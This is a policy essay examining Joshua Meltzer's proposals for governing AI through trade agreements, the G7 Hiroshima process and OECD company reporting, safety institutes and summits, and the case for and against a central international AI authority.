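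The AI clauses already in trade agreements require little of governments. Members of the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement promise to "endeavor" to promote ethical AI frameworks and to consider principles such as fairness and explainability. Australia and Singapore agreed to share research and industry practice. The free trade agreement between New Zealand and the UK goes furthest, with a commitment to take a risk-based approach to regulation and to cooperate on matters such as algorithmic transparency.

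Trade negotiations take years, and governments usually keep the drafts confidential, so the people affected by an AI clause may first see it when it is too late to change. The two steps partly solve the problem of speed, because a forum can act during negotiations, but they do less about secrecy. Meltzer points out that modern trade agreements require governments to publish proposed regulations and answer comments, but this duty applies to regulations that affect trade, and negotiators do not have to do the same for the agreement itself. A treaty is also hard to amend once several parliaments have approved it, which is a serious drawback when AI models change every few months.

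Meltzer's trade clauses are mainly for harms such as discrimination, misinformation and loss of privacy. He sets aside military uses of AI, related cybersecurity problems, and the question of how to align very capable AI with human goals, because he thinks the channels he proposes may not suit them.

### Basing AI rules on a risk assessment

Meltzer's most ambitious proposed clause draws on the SPS Agreement. Governments would have to base AI regulation on a risk assessment and say which risks they had assessed. Each government could still decide how much risk to accept, but it would have to explain any rule that restricted AI more than was needed to keep risk to that level.

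A government that wanted to ban chatbots that advise the public on doses of medicine would name the harm, poisoning from a wrong dose, and find out how likely it was. Testers might ask the leading chatbots 10,000 questions about doses and find 20 dangerous answers. The government could then set a limit of one in 10,000. Other governments could not object that this limit was too strict, but they could object to the ban itself. Suppose the government could instead require chatbots to copy doses from the official leaflet. If that rule cut dangerous answers to one in 10,000, it would meet the limit and keep the products on sale, and the government would have to explain why it had chosen a ban. If the rule still left five dangerous answers in 10,000, the ban would pass the test.

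Meltzer asks only for an explanation, which is milder than the SPS Agreement's ban on food safety measures that restrict trade more than necessary. He had favored risk-based rules since at least the USMCA. In his Brookings testimony, *United States International Trade Commission fact finding investigation*, he praised a clause that encourages risk-based approaches to cybersecurity, partly because it could stop governments from using security as an excuse for trade barriers.

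The test works for the dosage ban because someone can count the dangerous answers. It works much less well for a ban on AI companions for children if the government fears that years of use will leave them isolated, because nobody can have long-term evidence about a new product. A government that expects its trading partners to demand evidence may decide to wait for it, and any harm to children would continue in the meantime. Meltzer himself observes that foundation models are hard to assess because the developer may not foresee how other companies will use them.

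The SPS Agreement partly addresses this problem. When scientific evidence is insufficient, a government may act provisionally on the information it has if it seeks better evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. Meltzer does not mention this provision among the SPS rules he would copy, but an AI version would need it. Even then, governments might hesitate to act, because the EU lost the hormone case despite arguing that precaution justified its ban.

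Governments would also have to agree on what counts as a proper assessment. Meltzer favors the NIST framework because it gives organizations a procedure to follow and refers to international standards. A treaty could guard against American revisions by citing a specific version, but that version would gradually go out of date. The framework is also meant to help a company examine its own AI systems, while a government deciding whether to ban a product needs other evidence, such as accident figures and tests of the alternatives.

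### Procurement, computing power and the G7 code

Governments buy a lot of software, so their contracts can influence what developers build. Meltzer wants trade agreements to commit governments to basing AI purchases on international standards and treating foreign suppliers equally. The digital chapters of both the USMCA and RCEP exclude government procurement. ITIF considers this a flaw in the USMCA. However, Canada has floated a "sovereign cloud" for government data that would rely on the exclusion, according to *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade*, a guide from ICPA, an association of trade-compliance professionals. A government that wants control over its own computing is unlikely to promise foreign cloud companies equal treatment.

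Meltzer also wants lower barriers to chips, cloud services and other resources for building AI. He cites a survey of 450 professionals in the United States and Europe, in which access to computing power had overtaken access to data as the main challenge. The survey came from Run:ai, a company that sold software for managing AI chips and had a commercial interest in the result. One barrier he cites is Turkey's ban on public institutions using cloud services. He thinks rules against data localization could remove some of these barriers. However, a rule copied from the USMCA probably would not affect Turkey's ban, because of the same exclusion for procurement.

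The American government created some of the largest barriers to trade in AI chips. In October 2022 and October 2023, the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Meltzer acknowledges that US-China rivalry reduces trade in what foundation models need, but he leaves how to involve China outside the scope of his report. His proposal is legally compatible with the export controls because security exceptions like the USMCA's let governments keep them. In practice, it would open access mainly among countries that trust each other. Aaronson uses the term "AI nationalism" for policies that hamper foreign AI, whether or not governments intend this, and she mentions chip bans alongside demands for source code.

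In a later article for the Hinrich Foundation, a philanthropic group that promotes trade, Meltzer presents trade agreements as one venue among many. He suggests that a fairly small group of countries could address the risks of foundation models, but that spreading the benefits will probably take broader cooperation. Small trade agreements are therefore a poor fit for his goal of wider access to computing power.

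In the last major part of his 2023 proposal, Meltzer would have trade agreements cite the G7's voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as a set of steps for all developers of foundation models to take. The agreements would also make the code's provisions on sharing and disclosing information binding. Because trade agreements bind governments, each government would need a law or some other way to make its companies comply.

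The USMCA already contains a duty of this kind, requiring each government to have a legal framework that protects the personal information of people who trade online. But under a footnote, a government may satisfy this duty with laws that enforce companies' voluntary promises about privacy. A clause on the G7 code could easily end up allowing the same. That would still be better than a purely voluntary code, because a company could face penalties for breaking a promise to publish its safety tests, though it would have no new duties if it had promised nothing.

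### The WTO talks and the USMCA review

In October 2023, the month before Meltzer's report appeared, the United States withdrew its support for proposed WTO rules on data flows, localization and source code. The Monitor quotes the explanation that this would preserve the government's ability to regulate technology, particularly AI. Meltzer's report presents such rules as a possible result of the WTO talks and does not discuss the American decision. In his view, the rules supported AI development and left governments enough room to regulate, but the United States, which had done the most to promote them, now doubted that they left enough room. The negotiators' text of July 2024 contained no binding rules on data flows, localization or source code.

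The American withdrawal did not affect the USMCA. ICPA's tracker, which runs to October 2026, shows the USMCA's digital chapter still binding and unamended after the US government declined in July to renew the agreement. CCIA (2025), a lobby group for technology companies, asked governments not to change the chapter's existing text but suggested adding provisions on AI. ICPA found no comprehensive American or Mexican proposal on digital trade in published government texts.

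ICPA lists an AI side letter on source code and model weights among the possible changes. It could settle whether the ban on demanding source code covers weights. If the ban does cover them, the three governments will also need to say whether regulators may examine weights before a product goes on sale, and whether they may send an outside auditor to do it. Protecting weights without settling those questions would give developers more security and make AI harder to inspect.

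## The G7 Hiroshima process and the case against a central AI authority

Trade agreements take years to negotiate, so since 2023 governments have dealt with the most advanced AI mainly through summits, declarations and voluntary codes. In spring 2023, Sam Altman and two other founders of OpenAI proposed a single international authority for such AI, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

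Meltzer and his closest colleagues in the Forum oppose a central AI authority. He made their case with Cameron Kerry, Andrea Renda and Andrew Wyckoff, a former OECD official, in a short 2024 article on the UN and a longer paper in February 2025.

### The argument for many forums

*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) starts from the point that developers cannot fully explain how advanced models work, and that the models can change after release as other companies train them further. The risks also vary, and bias in a lending model, help with a bioweapon and the electricity use of data centers call for different experts and regulators. Many of the people who understand the models work for a few companies, so governments need those companies' cooperation. Finally, the United States and China both treat AI as a matter of national security, so a body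 that includes both can agree on less than a group of allies can.

The authors conclude that governments should use many linked forums with different members. If one forum stalls, another may make progress, and governments can see which approaches work. The authors accept that some forums will duplicate each other and some will fail as governments experiment. They consider it premature to consolidate these efforts in one organization.

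Rapid change is a good reason to avoid fixed rules, but a central body could revise its rules. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, can amend technical standards for aircraft without a new treaty. A central body could also consult outside experts, as the existing forums do. Distrust between the great powers is a stronger argument against a central body, because no inspector can enter an American or Chinese laboratory without that government's permission. But distrust also limits the smaller forums, and is why most of them leave out China, whose companies make some of the world's best models.

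Calling a central body "premature" suggests that one might make sense later, but the authors do not explain what would have to change first. Elsewhere in the paper they go further and predict that networked governance will remain the only form of cooperation able to keep up with AI. Their premises support the claim that a central body is premature much better than they support this prediction.

### The comparison with the internet

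The authors' model is the internet, which has no central governing body. If a cable breaks, data can take another route. Several organizations of engineers, companies and other users set the technical rules, with little government involvement. One of them, ICANN, manages domain names. The US government once appointed its board but later gave up its role, and Kerry worked on the new arrangement, first as an official and then as a lawyer.

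Kerry and colleagues admit that AI raises much broader policy questions than connecting computers does, and so needs more involvement from policymakers and the public. They also concede that the internet spread harmful information and that engineers had to add security and privacy protections later. The second concession is awkward for their argument, because fixing problems later is acceptable only if early failures are small enough to recover from.

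The comparison is also weak because a network must use the internet's common protocols to exchange data with the others, so almost all networks comply without enforcement, whereas a developer can ignore a voluntary AI code and go on selling its models. Rerouting also works because cables usually break one at a time, but the United States belonged to most of the important AI forums, and several of them weakened together when its policy changed in 2025.

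### From the White House to the G7

The paper's main example of a successful network is the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched as G7 president in May 2023. That July the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and eight more joined later. The companies promised to test their models for dangers, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. The wording left them a lot of discretion. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) quotes a passage under which the reports were to include safety evaluations "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose".

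The G7 built its code of conduct on these commitments and published it on October 30, 2023, just over three months later. The code asks developers of advanced AI to take 11 kinds of action, including identifying risks, reducing them and reporting publicly. A treaty would have taken longer to negotiate. But the G7 was partly writing down what leading companies had already agreed to do, so its speed is little evidence of how quickly it could agree on something those companies opposed.

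Japan then set up a Friends Group for other governments that supported the process. Japan's prime minister announced more than 49 members at its launch in May 2024, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. The 2025 paper counts 49 governments beyond the G7, or 56 including the G7's members. By March 2026 the group had 66 members, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Members support the "spirit" of the process, and the action plan they announced that month is voluntary. The growth shows that many governments want to be involved, but not that any developer has become more careful.

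### What companies report

The G7 also asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies were following the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD tried out a questionnaire in 2024 and launched it in February 2025. The original version had 39 questions in seven sections, on topics such as how a company identifies risks, protects its systems and handles incidents. Companies answer in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers. A bank choosing between two chatbots could, in principle, compare how their suppliers test for security flaws.

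The bank would often have struggled to do so with the early reports. Meltzer and nine co-authors reviewed the first 24 in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) and found that most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described testing programs but rarely gave error rates or other results, and most did not clearly separate what they were doing from what they planned to do. Some wrote about particular models and others about the whole company. These problems were partly due to the questions, many of which asked only whether a company did something. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all submitted reports and donate to Brookings, but the review is not flattering to them.

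The reviewers did find that filling in the questionnaire made some companies clarify who was responsible for what, and participants told OECD analysts that it improved communication among technical, legal and executive teams. These accounts come mostly from the companies themselves, which chose to take part and so have some reason to speak well of the exercise.

The OECD's public list contains 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026, up to November 19. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years, but Meta and xAI, two large American developers, are not on the list. A South Korean preparatory school has reported twice. French organizations submitted ten of the 2026 reports after submitting none in 2025, perhaps because France held the G7 presidency and promoted the scheme. The original rules required companies to be based in a country that belonged to the OECD or one of two related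 groups. This excluded Chinese developers and companies from 13 countries in the Friends Group itself, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version with separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or use AI. This should make the reports easier to compare. More than 50 organizations promised to use it, including the French developer Mistral AI, which was not yet on the list in mid-November. The OECD still does not check whether the answers are true.

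In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) describe the scheme as "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". They also examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies. Among the developers of general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15 percent acknowledged the risk of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The sample omits several leading developers because they were not publicly traded. Even so, the results suggest that companies free to choose what they report may say least about some of the gravest risks.

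Saeri and colleagues cite climate reporting as a precedent. After the UK required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8 percent relative to European competitors. AI risk is much harder to measure than emissions, so compulsory AI reporting might achieve less, but the UK result still lends some support to Meltzer's proposal to make the G7 code's reporting provisions binding through trade agreements.

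### Why Meltzer prefers the G7

Writing alone in 2023, Meltzer called the G7 the most likely place for effective discussions on AI. Its members have much of the world's computing power, AI talent and technology companies, and it had been discussing AI since 2016. The host also invites other countries each year. The G20 includes China and Russia, and he thought their rivalry with the West would prevent much progress there. He expected the same problem at the WTO, which was already struggling to agree on new trade issues.

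Meltzer concedes three drawbacks of relying on scattered forums: they exclude some governments and other interested groups, they duplicate work, and progress in one may never reach another. The Friends Group only partly solves the exclusion problem, since its members joined after the G7 had written the code. Trade policy is an example of the third drawback. In 2025, more than a year after Meltzer proposed using trade agreements to carry the forums' results into binding law, he and his co-authors wrote that these agreements had so far done little about AI governance.

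### The safety institutes and the summits

Meltzer's 2023 report left military AI and the alignment of superhuman AI to forums other than the G7 and the TTC. In October 2024, he and Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, wrote about one of those forums in a Brookings paper, *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*. The paper covers the summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and the government AI safety institutes that grew out of them.

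Meltzer and Triolo want the institutes to agree on how to test advanced models, how to check that a developer's safeguards work, and how much risk is too much. The limit on risk is the hardest to agree on. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define "intolerable" risks and not to deploy models that exceeded their thresholds, but each company sets its own. One company could keep this promise by holding back a model that helps a beginner make a known toxin, while another could keep it by holding back only a model that helps an expert invent a new one. Common thresholds would remove this difference, but the institutes were not regulators and could not impose them.

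China signed the Bletchley declaration and attended the Seoul summit, but did not sign the declaration there. One Chinese company, Zhipu, joined the companies' promise, which Meltzer and Triolo interpret as Beijing's way of testing what would happen if its leading developers took part. They treat the role of China's government, companies and safety researchers as a critical question for the next summit, but do not propose a formal place for them. In his Hinrich Foundation article, Meltzer suggests starting with narrow subjects on which interests should align, such as the use of AI in the command of nuclear weapons.

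The 2024 paper therefore fills part of the gap that Meltzer left in 2023 by giving severe risks from advanced models their own forum, though it includes nothing specific about alignment. Oddly, this means he would use binding trade rules for harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, but voluntary cooperation for dangers that could be far worse.

Meltzer and Triolo worried that the process would lose its focus on safety, and it largely did. The Paris meeting in February 2025, called the "AI Action Summit", had a much broader agenda, and the United States and the UK refused to sign its declaration. India hosted an "AI Impact Summit" a year later. The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the US renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institutes' network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and now describes its work as measurement,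 evaluation and science. Its members have run joint tests of models, so some of the technical cooperation has continued despite the change in politics.

### The case for a central body

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Should the UN govern global AI?*, object that setting up bodies like the IAEA "was the work of decades". This is only partly right. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953 and it opened in 1957. Its inspection system took decades to develop, but governments founded the agency before that system was complete.

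Meltzer makes a better objection in the Hinrich Foundation article, which is that nuclear technology has a few well-known uses, while AI is useful almost everywhere and private companies develop most of it. Inspectors would also find AI models harder to track than uranium, because anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. A central body might instead monitor the large data centers where developers train advanced models, since these are expensive and hard to hide. That would leave most ordinary uses of AI to national regulators.

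Many advocates of new institutions do not want one agency to govern everything. Lewis Ho and colleagues, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), describe four possible bodies: one to build scientific consensus on AI's risks and opportunities, one to set safety standards and possibly monitor compliance, one to widen access to AI, and one to bring researchers together to work on safety. Meltzer's 2023 report cites their paper and replies that existing forums already do, or could do, much of what such proposals call for. He is largely right about scientific reports and standards, but none of the forums he relies on has inspectors who can check whether a developer follows its rules.

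Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp weighed the two approaches in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). A single body can save effort and have more political influence. It also helps poorer countries, which cannot afford to send experts to a dozen forums, and makes it harder for powerful governments to take each issue to the forum that favors them. But central bodies tend to be slow, and they often have to choose between strict rules with few members and weak rules with many. Cihon, Maas and Kemp warn that getting stuck with a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. Their warning supports Kerry and colleagues on timing, but the point about poorer countries counts against them, because governments with more diplomats have an advantage when there are many forums.

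A central body could also use trade law. Robert Trager and colleagues, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), propose an organization that would certify whether countries properly oversee their AI developers. Other governments would ban imports of goods made with AI from countries that failed certification. This would give reluctant governments a strong reason to comply, but it would use trade policy to punish countries, whereas Meltzer mostly wants to use it to remove barriers. The importing governments might also have to defend the bans under WTO rules.

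### Developers and governments that decline

A voluntary forum cannot bind a developer that stays out, but it can make staying out less attractive. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments count a good report in a company's favor when they buy AI. National law is more reliable. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, but it must still obey the AI Act if it offers its models in Europe.

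A central body would not necessarily solve the harder problem of reluctant governments. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. American governments of both parties have resisted a larger UN role in AI. *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024) describes a confidential paper in which Biden officials questioned the need for new UN institutions. The General Assembly nevertheless created a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against the appointments.

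The panel assesses evidence and cannot tell governments what to do, which is close to the convening role that Kerry and colleagues wanted for the UN. It could go ahead without American support, but it cannot make American companies show it their unreleased models. Oweke warns in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* that if the dialogue fails, national rules may drift further apart and cross-border harms may become harder to manage.

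The White House has more influence than the OECD over the companies that matter most. Meta was one of seven companies that made commitments to the White House in July 2023, but it has never reported under the G7 code. This suggests that pressure from a company's own government works better than an invitation from the OECD, though making a promise is also easier than writing a detailed report. The White House commitments were also voluntary, however, and no Chinese developer joined them.

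The G7 could still ask more of the companies that do take part. The OECD could use its questionnaire to ask which parts of a report outside auditors have checked, who the auditors were and what they found, as Bogen and colleagues recommend. A bank comparing two suppliers would then know which of their answers no outside auditor had checked.
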